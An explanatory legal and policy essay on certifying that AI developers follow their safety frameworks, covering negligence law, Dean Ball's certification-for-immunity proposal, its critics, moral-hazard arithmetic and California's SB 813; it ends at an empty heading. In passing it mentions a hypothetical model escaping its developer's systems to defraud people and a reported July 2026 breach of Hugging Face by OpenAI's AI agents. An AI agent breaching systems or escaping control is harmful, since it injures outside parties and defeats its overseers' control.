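# Government certification that AI developers follow their safety frameworks, and who is liable when a certified developer causes harm

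## What a certificate says and what legal effect it can have

Under some proposals for regulating AI, a public body, or a private auditor licensed by the government, would examine an AI developer and certify that it has followed its safety framework. A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will assess and reduce the severe risks those models might create. Some proposals would also give a certified developer some protection when people sue it for harm its models caused. No public body appears to issue such certificates yet, but governments have certified aircraft and approved drugs for decades, and the lawsuits and accidents that followed are the best guide to what an AI certificate would do.

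### Adherence, adequacy and safety

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a framework as a corporate policy that describes how a developer manages risk and justifies the claim that it keeps risk acceptable. A typical framework covers how the developer looks for risks, the thresholds at which a model needs extra precautions, what those precautions are, when the developer will pause, and who inside the company decides. Frameworks mostly address catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or humans losing control of an AI system. Twelve developers had published one by the end of 2025.

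A certifier could assess whether the developer did what it promised in its framework (adherence), whether the framework, if followed, reduces the risk enough (adequacy), or whether the model is safe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first two as "compliance reviews" and "adequacy reviews".

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model's skill at breaking into computer networks, and to hold back any model that gets into more than two of ten practice networks. Its testers give the model written instructions but no hacking software. The new model gets into one network, so the developer releases it. A certifier checks the logs and correctly certifies that the developer followed its framework. Four months later, criminals connect the model to hacking software that anyone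 can download and shut down a hospital. The developer kept every promise, but the model was not safe, and the framework was inadequate because testing without hacking software missed the obvious way to misuse the model. Better frameworks make it more likely that a certified developer's models are safe, but they can't guarantee it, since even a good test can miss something.

Adherence is the easiest of these findings to check, but checking it isn't always easy. In its first framework, OpenAI described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Anthropic wrote in its 2025 framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which is optional and so can't be violated. Homewood and colleagues cite both passages, warn that reviews of vague commitments can become box-ticking, and suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. A legal reward for adherence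 would work against this, because it would give developers that want a certificate a reason to promise little and in vague terms.

### Who signs the certificate

In direct certification, a public body examines the developer's records and signs the certificate. The bodies most likely to do this are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British government. A government can instead license private auditors, often called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to examine the records and sign the certificate, in which case it vouches for the auditor and only indirectly for the developer.

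*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private audits would avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. The proposed audits would cover much more than whether a developer follows its safety framework. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify the developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against outside standards.

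It is less clear that suitable private auditors exist. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research scored high on AI expertise and low on experience with compliance reviews, while the Big Four accounting firms showed the opposite pattern, so the paper's more ambitious option pairs the two. Auditors also have a financial incentive to pass a large client, because they want to keep its business and may be selling it other services. Their need to protect their reputation somewhat reduces this bias.

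The choice also decides whom a victim could sue over a wrong certificate. A victim can sue a private auditor like any other company, but a government has sovereign immunity, meaning that nobody can sue it without its consent. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked, but did not decide, whether auditors should answer for faulty audits "also as public fiduciaries", that is, to the public as well as to their clients.

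### Negligence, and what compliance is worth in court

The hospital would sue the developer under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, and most naturally for negligence. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a casebook chapter, takes the elements of negligence from a 2011 New Hampshire case. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Breach usually means a failure to take reasonable care. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the expected harm it would prevent, PL, which is the probability of an accident times the loss. Reasonable care requires the precaution if B < PL. Suppose that testing the model with ordinary hacking software would have cost the developer $300,000 and cut the chance of a $40 million shutdown by two percentage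 points. PL is then $800,000, which is more than the test would have cost, so the developer was negligent to skip it.

American common law (the law judges make case by case) has long treated a company's compliance with government regulations as evidence that it took care, but not as conclusive evidence. The usual starting point is *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), in which the Supreme Court held that a jury could find a railroad negligent even though it had taken the precautions a statute required at a crossing, because no legislature can fix in advance what care every crossing will need. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, adopted the rule in section 288C of its second Restatement of torts, which says that compliance does not prevent a finding of negligence "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions".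 Section 4(b) of its Restatement on products liability applies the same approach to defective products.

In negligence law, violating a safety statute counts for more than complying with one. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an unexcused violation is negligence in itself if the statute is meant to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the victim. From the 1980s, critics argued that treating compliance and violation differently disrespected expert regulators. A 1991 American Law Institute study supported them, arguing in part that an agency sees a whole field while a jury sees one accident. Other scholars replied that agencies have failings of their own.

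Geistfeld thinks the mismatch is only apparent. Suppose a regulator considered one risk, PL₁, and required a precaution against it, but the developer's duty also covers a second risk, PL₂. A court can accept everything the regulator decided, treat the regulation as a minimum, and still require a precaution with a higher cost, B₂, so long as B₂ < PL₁ + PL₂. But compliance can be a complete defense if the regulator weighed all the relevant risks and feasible precautions and then chose what it believed to be the best level of safety, because the regulator has already answered the question before the jury.

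Courts defer to regulators because a public authority has made a decision about safety. They have little reason to defer to a certificate of adherence, because the developer chose the precautions in its safety framework. The certifier confirms only that the developer followed them, without judging whether they were adequate. Courts would have much more reason to defer to a certificate of adequacy from an agency that had examined the full range of risks.

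A framework is closer to an industry's own customs, for which the leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges north from Virginia passed a safe harbor in Delaware and met a gale off New Jersey, where two barges sank. The tugs would have taken shelter if they had received the radio forecasts, but their receivers didn't work. No statute required receivers on such tugs. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper*, still held the tug owner at fault, relying on evidence that nearly all coastal tugs used radio. On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, found no general custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with sets. He upheld the ruling anyway because receivers were cheap and reliable, and a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. An AI developer that tests without hacking software could likewise be held at fault, even if its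 competitors do the same.

### The possible legal effects, from weakest to strongest

Legislators can replace the common-law rule with one that gives a certificate more or less weight. The table applies the main options to the hospital's lawsuit, on the assumption that the hospital lost $40 million and has good evidence that the developer should have run the better test.

| Effect of the certificate | What the hospital must prove | What the developer must prove | Result |
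|---|---|---|---|
| None | Duty, breach, causation and injury | Nothing; the jury never hears of the certificate | Hospital recovers $40 million |
| Admissible evidence | The same, against a developer that can show the jury its certificate | Nothing | $40 million, if the jury finds the missing test more telling than the certificate |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The same, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | That it held the certificate | $40 million if the hospital overcomes the presumption; otherwise nothing |
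| Affirmative defense | The same | That it held the certificate and met every condition of the defense | Nothing if the developer succeeds; $40 million if it fails |
| Cap on damages (say, $10 million) | The same | That the cap covers this model and this harm | $10 million |
| Immunity or preemption | That its claim falls outside the bar | That the bar covers the claim | Nothing; the court dismisses the case without weighing the developer's care |

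Pennsylvania has a rule like the one in the first row. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* (2024) reports that the state's supreme court upheld a ruling that kept a manufacturer from telling the jury it had met government and industry standards. That was a strict liability case, in which the maker's care is irrelevant and liability depends on whether the product was defective. So the hospital could use the rule only if it sued over a defective product rather than over negligence. Most states admit such evidence but don't treat it as decisive, according to Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance*.

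The second row is the ordinary rule. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource as *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with industry or government standards "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". A certificate could also help the developer defend against punitive damages, the extra sum a court may add to punish bad conduct. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc finds that courts considering punitive damages generally favor companies that followed industry standards, but not those that knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn of it or fix it. Certification can give a developer that knowledge. If the certifier's file shows that staff had raised the problem of hacking software and management did nothing, the hospital will want to introduce the file as evidence.

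A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw unless the other side proves the contrary. A presumption of care may add little, because the hospital already had to prove carelessness and its burden stays roughly the same. Its effect depends on how much evidence the hospital needs to overcome it and on what the judge tells the jury about it. Presumptions of this kind already exist for products that comply with safety regulations. Law Journal Newsletters (2017) describes statutes in Texas and Michigan under which compliance helps the manufacturer but a violation creates no matching presumption against it.

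If the developer proves an affirmative defense, it wins even if the hospital shows that the developer was careless. What the developer must prove depends on how the defense is worded. If the defense requires actual adherence to the framework, the hospital can use the developer's records to try to show that the certifier made a mistake. If the certificate alone is enough, the developer is protected even when the certifier was wrong. Legislators can also change their minds about how much legal effect a certificate should have. California's SB 813 originally offered a legal defense but was later changed to treat certification as evidence.

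The table's order is approximate. If an affirmative defense succeeds, the hospital recovers nothing, which is worse for the hospital than a $10 million cap. But the developer may fail to prove the defense, while a cap limits the developer's losses even if it loses on every issue at trial. Immunity and preemption end the case earliest. Immunity protects the developer from the suit itself, and preemption means federal law displaces the state tort claim, as it does for some federally approved medical products.

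Under the affirmative defense and every effect listed below it, the hospital can prove negligence and still not be fully compensated. If the certificate covers only adherence to the framework, the developer is also protected by a standard it wrote itself. Some commenters to the NTIA doubted that AI companies should have safe harbors (rules that shield a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions) for harm their systems cause. One, the Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability.

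### The Texas defense

A Texas statute that took effect on January 1, 2026, already ties a legal defense to an AI risk framework. Fryc describes it as an affirmative defense for companies that comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, or with a similar recognized framework. The wording in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) is narrower. To use this defense, a company must substantially comply with the generative AI edition of NIST's guide or another recognized framework, and must also discover its own violation through an internal review process. The statute separately protects companies that learn of a violation through testing, through following state agencies' guidelines, or from someone else's feedback.

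The defense is also limited to suits by the state attorney general for civil penalties or an injunction, and the chapter gives private plaintiffs no right to sue. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. Most of the prohibitions on developers apply only if the developer acted with intent, for example to encourage people to harm themselves or to discriminate unlawfully.

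The developer in the hospital case was careless but intended no harm, so the attorney general would probably have no case under the chapter and the defense would never come up. The defense also would not protect the developer from the hospital's own negligence suit. The chapter has no certifier, so a company relying on the NIST clause would have to show in court, with its own evidence, that it had substantially complied.

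## Dean Ball's proposal: certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a certificate that would block many of the lawsuits that victims can still bring themselves under the Texas defense. Dean Ball was then a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and at Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored a similar bill, California's SB 813. He drew heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which had circulated since 2023 and proposed that governments license private regulators to compete for developers' business.

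### How the exchange would work

A legislature would create a commission to license private standards bodies. To get a license, a body would have to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. Joining would be voluntary for developers. A developer that joined would choose a body, undergo a yearly audit, and receive a certificate if it met that body's standards.

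While the certificate lasted, it would protect the developer from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (far more careless than ordinary negligence requires). The private body could withdraw the certificate from a developer that stopped complying. The commission would audit the private bodies periodically and could revoke the license of any that had been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

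The safe harbor applies only to tort, so a developer would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights statutes. It also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped from the developer's systems during testing and began defrauding people, its victims could sue. An earlier version on Ball's blog, *putting private governance into action*, would have removed all tort liability in the state.

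The hospital from the earlier example would probably lose its case against the developer under either version, because criminals misused the model and the developer's failure to test it with hacking software was careless but probably not grossly negligent. The hospital could still sue the criminals if they were found. But the certificate would mean more than a certificate of adherence, because the licensed body writes the standards. A competent body would probably have required the missing test, which might have prevented the shutdown. Ball expects this kind of prevention to be worth more than the right to sue.

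Ball would accept weaker protection. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to harms below a threshold; he suggests $500 million in property damage. Above that, developers would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Or the legislature could offer only the presumption for every claim, though he thinks some developers might then decline to join.

### Ball's case against lawsuits

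Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. When someone defrauds people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Negligence law usually limits a company's liability to harms it could reasonably have foreseen, but Ball doubts that this limit would narrow AI developers' liability much, because people use intelligence in everything they do. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells spring water that gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers then do.

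The spring example is a better argument against unlimited liability than against liability for negligence, because a careful seller would owe nothing under negligence law. An AI developer can also do much more about misuse than a phone company can. Ball himself lists monitoring use for illicit requests and making safeguards hard to bypass among the jobs for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI development to nuclear power, where an operator that failed to secure its plant stays liable for harm that outsiders cause.

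His practical objections are stronger. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would be the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed, however little it was to blame. He also reports that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program gives injured people another way to get compensation, which Ball's proposal doesn't do. A victim who can't sue the developer and can't collect from the criminal would get nothing.

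Other legal writers have more faith in the courts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general tort and contract law is ready for new technology. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, would let a victim reach a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless if the model behaved much like a human criminal. Ball doesn't want to abolish the common law either. A federal bill he drafted later, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, lists among its purposes "to clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI.

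The blog version also argues that liability gives developers a reason to keep dangers secret. Suppose a developer discovers a rare but catastrophic danger that nobody outside the company knows about and that would be expensive to fix. If it publishes the discovery, a court may later find that the danger was foreseeable, whereas if it keeps quiet, it can argue that nobody could have known. Ball is right that this is a bad incentive, but his certificate would only partly remove it. A developer would lose the safe harbor if its own files proved it reckless, so it would still have some reason not to write the danger down.

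### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Ball wants several private bodies to compete to certify developers, because he thinks a single government regulator would be short of money, slow to adopt new technology and exposed to lobbying by every profession that AI threatens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, published the most detailed criticism of this part of the plan in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He expects developers to pick the most lenient certifier, just as companies selling securities before the 2008 financial crisis shopped for the agency that would give the best credit rating.

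Ball anticipated the problem and proposes a power to revoke certifiers' licenses. In a blog post, he imagines a developer called Ganthropic that informally agrees with its certifier to skip an expensive security fix. An attacker then steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. The certifier loses its license, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including BlopenAI, which did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency.

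This would help, but probably less than Ball hopes. BlopenAI can get a new certificate from another certifier, so its punishment may be brief. If most of the leading developers had chosen the same certifier, revoking that certifier's license would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under heavy pressure to find a milder response. Ball also doesn't say whether the users whose data was stolen could sue Ganthropic after the revocation, or whether only later victims could.

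Weil adds that a commission able to police the certifiers would need the technical expertise and independence that governments supposedly lack, and that if governments had both, they would have much less reason to outsource the work. This objection goes a little too far, because finding out after an accident that a certifier ignored a known flaw takes less expertise than writing good standards beforehand. But a commission that can only do the easier job will usually act after someone has been hurt.

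Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but appliance buyers want strict tests because they are usually the ones a faulty appliance might injure. Because much of the risk from AI falls on people who didn't buy the product, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk also pays if its assessment is wrong.

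### Why a developer would join

Because the scheme is voluntary, it works only if developers fear lawsuits. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports much of the proposal but objects to this dependence. If a state made its tort law cheaper and more predictable, developers would have less reason to submit to audits, so anyone who wanted the scheme to succeed would have a reason to leave tort law as it is. Ball answered that he "rejects the casino" of random liability. Leicht replies that the scheme keeps random liability in place, both as a threat to developers and for every new technology that has no certificate to protect it.

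A safe harbor may also mean little to a company that expects its next model to transform the world, since any lawsuit would arrive years later. The private certifier has no power to stop the company from releasing the model. Leicht returns to this point in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, where he argues that only a government can intervene before the harm, and that governments will lose the expertise to do so if private bodies take over the routine work. He also expects national security to cause trouble, because a government might exempt its favored developers from the scheme or demand such strict security from certifiers that few new ones could enter the market.

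Kierans and colleagues suggest that protection short of full immunity, such as the liability cap Congress gave nuclear operators in 1957, can also persuade companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Either kind of protection has to be large enough to make the audits worthwhile for developers, and it could also change how they behave.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when a party has less incentive to take care because others bear the cost of its failures. In Weil's version, a shield leads a developer to do what earns the shield instead of whatever would reduce the risk most cheaply. Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on what the developer would have done without the shield.

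Suppose a developer's model could cause $10 billion of harm, and the developer can choose among three levels of care.

| Level of care | Yearly cost of care | Yearly risk of the harm | Expected harm per year | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million |
| B | $40 million | 1% | $100 million | $140 million |
| C | $100 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $120 million |

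The total cost to society is lowest at C. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes, and can afford to, faces the costs in the last column, so it also chooses C. Now suppose a legislature gives immunity to any developer that reaches B. At B the developer spends $40 million and owes no damages. Moving to C would cost it another $60 million and bring it no benefit, so it chooses B, and the total cost to society rises from $120 million to $140 million.

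Lawsuits are expensive too, as Ball could fairly object. If lawyers and administration took half of every award, that would add $10 million a year to the social cost of C, which would still be lower than that of B.

The result is different for a developer that can pay only $3 billion before it goes bankrupt, because it ignores the other $7 billion, which nobody can collect. Under ordinary liability A costs it $60 million a year (2 percent of $3 billion), B costs $70 million and C costs $106 million, so it chooses A. If B earns immunity, B costs it only $40 million, so it chooses B instead. The social cost falls from $200 million to $140 million. Even the victims gain on average, although they can no longer recover anything. Their expected loss after compensation falls from $140 million a year ($200 million of harm minus $60 million recovered) to $100 million. But the people who are actually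 harmed get nothing instead of sharing $3 billion.

The same arithmetic gives the developer's choice for any amount it can pay, and for a certificate that requires C instead of B.

| Most the developer can pay | Ordinary liability | Immunity for reaching B | Immunity for reaching C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2 billion | A | A | A |
| $2 billion to $4 billion | A | B | A |
| $4 billion to $6 billion | B | B | B |
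| $6 billion to $7.5 billion | B | B | C |
| Over $7.5 billion | C | B | C |

Immunity at B improves care only in the second row and reduces it in the last. In the two rows between them, the developer would have chosen B anyway, so the certificate just takes compensation away from victims. A certificate that requires C never reduces care, but the developer with $3 billion won't pay $100 million for it when A costs $60 million. A voluntary scheme with a low standard therefore leads developers that can pay for the harm they cause to take less care, but if the standard is high, developers that can't pay for the harm won't join.

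In the table, the developer pays whenever the harm occurs, no matter how careful it was. Under negligence law, a developer at C would owe nothing. C is reasonable care here because the step from B to C costs $60 million and prevents $80 million of expected harm. The developer that can pay in full would still choose C, and the one with $3 billion would still choose A.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the general theory in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Liability alone produces too little care because some companies can't pay for the harm they cause and others aren't sued. Regulation alone fails because the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets a standard that is too low for some and too high for others. Shavell found that using both is generally best. A minimum standard forces some care from companies that have little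 reason to fear liability, and liability gives the others a reason to go beyond the minimum. If the law in the example required everyone to reach B and left liability in place, the developer with $3 billion would choose B and the developer with $10 billion would choose C.

That is better than granting immunity at B, which puts both of them at B. Shavell adds the standard to liability, while Ball offers protection from liability in exchange for meeting the standard. Ball cites a companion article by Shavell, but only to support the point that the common law can adapt to harms as they appear. Ball offers this trade because his scheme is voluntary and has to give developers a reason to join. Shavell's combination needs a legislature willing to make the standard compulsory.

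Weil's insurance requirement addresses the developer's inability to pay. Suppose the developer with $3 billion had to insure the full $10 billion, and the insurer could see how careful it was. The insurer would charge about $200 million a year at A, $100 million at B and $20 million at C, so the developer would choose C. Weil concedes, though, that no private insurer could cover a loss as large as $16 trillion, an estimate he cites for what COVID-19 cost the United States. He would add public backstops and make every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused.

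The same company can belong in different rows of the table for different harms. A large developer can easily pay for a $40 million hospital shutdown, so immunity would weaken its reason to prevent one, but it couldn't pay for a pandemic, so a certificate might be the only thing that made it take more care. In his earlier essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball says that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such enormous losses.

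This makes the $500 million threshold look odd. It would remove liability for harms that a large developer could pay for and restore it for those that would bankrupt the company. There is a middle range, above the threshold but within the developer's means, where restoring liability would do some good. Weil also argues that the precautions against insurable harms and against catastrophes are largely the same, which he illustrates with the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026. If he is right, a safe harbor for smaller harms would also weaken protection against the largest ones. (Hugging Face could have sued even under Ball's scheme, since OpenAI was running the agents itself.)

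All of this depends on whether companies respond to expected costs as the arithmetic predicts, and the history of federally approved medical products offers some evidence.

### When the developer writes the standard

In Ball's scheme, a developer can look for a more lenient certifier, but it can't write the standards itself. It could if the certificate only confirmed that it follows its own safety framework. Suppose the law gave immunity to any developer that followed its framework, and the developer with $10 billion had promised level C. It could rewrite the framework to promise only A, follow it at no cost, and keep the immunity. Its yearly costs would fall from $120 million to nothing, while the yearly cost to society would rise from $120 million to $200 million. Society would be worse off than with immunity at B, even though the certifier had made no mistake.

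Few developers would go that far, because customers, employees and journalists read these frameworks, and a court might consider a developer reckless if it deliberately promised almost nothing. But the incentive also affects smaller decisions. A developer that intends to operate at C has a reason to promise only B, because it could lose its certificate if it promised C and narrowly fell short. Even if it still operated at C, the public would then learn less from its framework about what it does.

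Developers can already remove even central commitments from the frameworks they write. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No certificate depended on the pledge, and the change may have had nothing to do with liability.

A legislature could require notice before a developer weakens its framework, or require the certifier to judge past conduct by the version in force at the time. Those rules would stop a developer from rewriting its promises after an accident, but not from promising little from the start. To prevent that, someone other than the developer has to set the minimum a framework must contain for following it to earn any protection, which requires judging whether a framework is adequate.

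## California's SB 813: from a legal defense to a piece of evidence

California's legislature spent seventeen months considering a trade like Ball's. SB 813 at first gave certified developers a defense that would have defeated almost any injury claim. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, all that remained was one sentence making an audit relevant evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions, votes and committee analyses, with excerpts from supporters' and opponents' letters.

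### The defense and the presumption

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the entire text of SB 813, an unrelated bill he had introduced a month earlier, with a proposal for certifying AI. The state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. If AI injured someone or damaged property, MRO certification at the time of the plaintiff's injuries would be "an affirmative defense to liability". The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

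That went further than Ball's proposal, because a certified developer could have won even if it had been reckless or had caused the harm by its own use of the model. The text didn't limit the defense to developers, so a company that merely used a certified model could probably have relied on it too.

The certificate alone was enough for the defense, so the hospital from the earlier example would have lost its $40 million claim even if it proved the certifier had made a mistake. The attorney general could have revoked the MRO's designation because a certified model had caused "a significant harm", but that wouldn't have helped the hospital, because the defense depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened.

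Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball had worked, sponsored the bill. The bill's opening findings included the claim that "reducing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation". In their analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff called the defense an "immunity shield" and described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", a role that would let it issue the certificates that the bill would make valuable. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the bill would create a "certification shield" and suggested that organizations with the right expertise consider applying to become MROs.

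Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers, opposed the bill. Its members had reason to dislike a defense that would have ended many of their clients' cases. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. In its 2026 letters, the chamber objected mainly to California having its own auditing standards, which it thought would raise costs, especially for small companies.

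On April 29, 2025, the Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10 to 0, with amendments that replaced the defense with "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care". A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

This change removed most of the protection. The defense would have worked against any claim for injury or property damage, including a strict liability claim over a defective product, but a presumption of care doesn't help against strict liability claims, which don't depend on whether the developer was careful. The presumption would also have added little protection against negligence claims, because the hospital already needed an expert to prove carelessness, and the same expert could have overcome the presumption.

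The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025, and it didn't move again that year.

### The 2026 versions

McNerney dropped the presumption in January 2026. Under the new text, a California AI Standards and Safety Commission would designate the private certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). They would still certify models, but the bill no longer gave a certificate any effect in court.

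*SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, records the arguments made that month for and against the bill. Fathom still recommended it as a form of "legal risk mitigation", although the text no longer reduced anyone's legal risk. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained correctly that the bill "lacks clear incentives", since certification would have given developers no legal benefit. The opponents still included the trial lawyers and several consumer and digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation. By July, the trial lawyers and these groups were no longer on the Assembly privacy committee's list of opponents, and the remaining opponents came from business.

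In June, McNerney rewrote the bill again. The commission would now publish two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and one for going well beyond it. On July 1, the Assembly privacy committee added the sentence on liability that remains in the final law, under which an audit against one of the commission's published standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The committee's analysis attributes the addition to feedback from stakeholders without naming them. By then Fathom was promoting certification as a "market advantage", a benefit that doesn't depend on tort law.

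Legislative staff estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to oversee standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. On August 24, an amendment removed the commission and its standards, and gave the job of choosing IVOs to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. That dealt with both objections, but nobody would now write the standards mentioned in the sentence on liability, so the drafters changed "published" to "identified" in that sentence.

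The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, objected that the bill gave "undefined" standards significance in lawsuits and might turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". Anthropic supported the bill because IVOs could "check the homework" of AI developers by examining the models themselves. On August 30, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate agreed to the changes by 37 to 0.

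### What the law does

The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to write criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system, has qualified staff, and is independent of the companies it examines. Developers don't have to hire one. The state disclaims any "recommendation or endorsement" of an AI system, and the agency must post a similar notice on its website. A developer therefore can't tell a jury that California approved its model, only that it hired an auditor the state considers competent. The act doesn't protect an IVO from being sued over a careless audit.

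A last-minute amendment weakened the rules on independence. The August 24 text barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Two days later, the amendment removed the word "financial" and allowed the company to pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An IVO paid this way still has an interest in keeping the company as a client.

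The sentence on liability applies to any lawsuit claiming that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI caused harm. In such a case, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. This is close to the common-law rule on compliance with regulations, so it probably changes little in an ordinary negligence case beyond making it easier for the developer to show the jury the audit. It may matter more under strict liability, where a judge might otherwise consider the developer's precautions irrelevant.

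Some of the wording will cause arguments:

- The act doesn't define an identified standard. The agency has to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and its working groups will advise on identifying standards. If the agency merely considers NIST's guide, a court may have to decide whether an audit based on that guide counts.
- The auditor doesn't have to be an IVO, because the sentence covers any audit that follows an identified standard.
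- The July version covered audits "performed on the system or model". The final version lacks those words, so an audit of the company's internal procedures could count even if the auditor never examined the model that caused the harm.

### A clean audit in court

An audit under this law could come close to certifying that a developer follows its safety framework. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so checking a developer's compliance with SB 53 involves checking whether it followed its framework.

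Suppose the developer in the hospital case commissioned such an audit, and the auditor correctly found that the developer had tested the model on ten practice networks, as its framework promised, and had followed its rule on when to release. The developer would show the jury the report and call the auditor to testify about how thorough the check was. It would argue that a careless company doesn't invite outsiders to inspect its work. If the hospital asked for punitive damages, the report would help show that the developer hadn't ignored a known danger.

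The hospital could accept every finding in the report and still argue that the framework called for a poor test when a better one was well worth the cost. It could also point out that the developer paid for the audit, or that the auditor did the work before the developer finished the model. On these facts the hospital should usually win, because the audit is hardly evidence about whether the framework should have required the better test.

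The audit would be much stronger evidence if an IVO had examined the model itself and concluded that the testing was good enough. The hospital's expert would then have to persuade the jury that an independent specialist was wrong. The hospital could still make that argument under the final law, whereas the spring 2025 version of the bill would have ended its case.

### An audit that found faults

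If the auditor recommended testing the model with ordinary hacking software and the developer released it without doing so, the report would be the hospital's best evidence on both negligence and punitive damages. It would prove that the auditor had warned the developer and told it what to do.

The developer can point out that under the act, nobody is liable "solely for failure to comply" with a standard, so the hospital must still prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the shutdown. If the auditor had complained only about late paperwork, the finding would have nothing to do with the hospital's loss. If the developer had fixed the fault before releasing the model, it could use the same report to show that it took its auditor seriously.

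Read literally, the sentence on liability favors even a developer that failed its audit, because it makes relevant the fact that an audit took place rather than what the audit found. A developer could try to tell the jury about the audit while keeping the findings out. I doubt many judges would allow this, since it would mislead the jury about what the auditor had concluded.

If the auditor found that the developer had broken its own framework, the hospital could also argue that the developer had violated SB 53. The violation might count as negligence in itself, but only if a court decided that SB 53 was meant to protect people like the hospital's patients from this kind of harm.

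According to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq, an audit under the act may give companies "some protection" if someone sues. That is true only if the audit is favorable, because an unfavorable one is just as relevant and helps the plaintiff.

### Would a developer want an audit?

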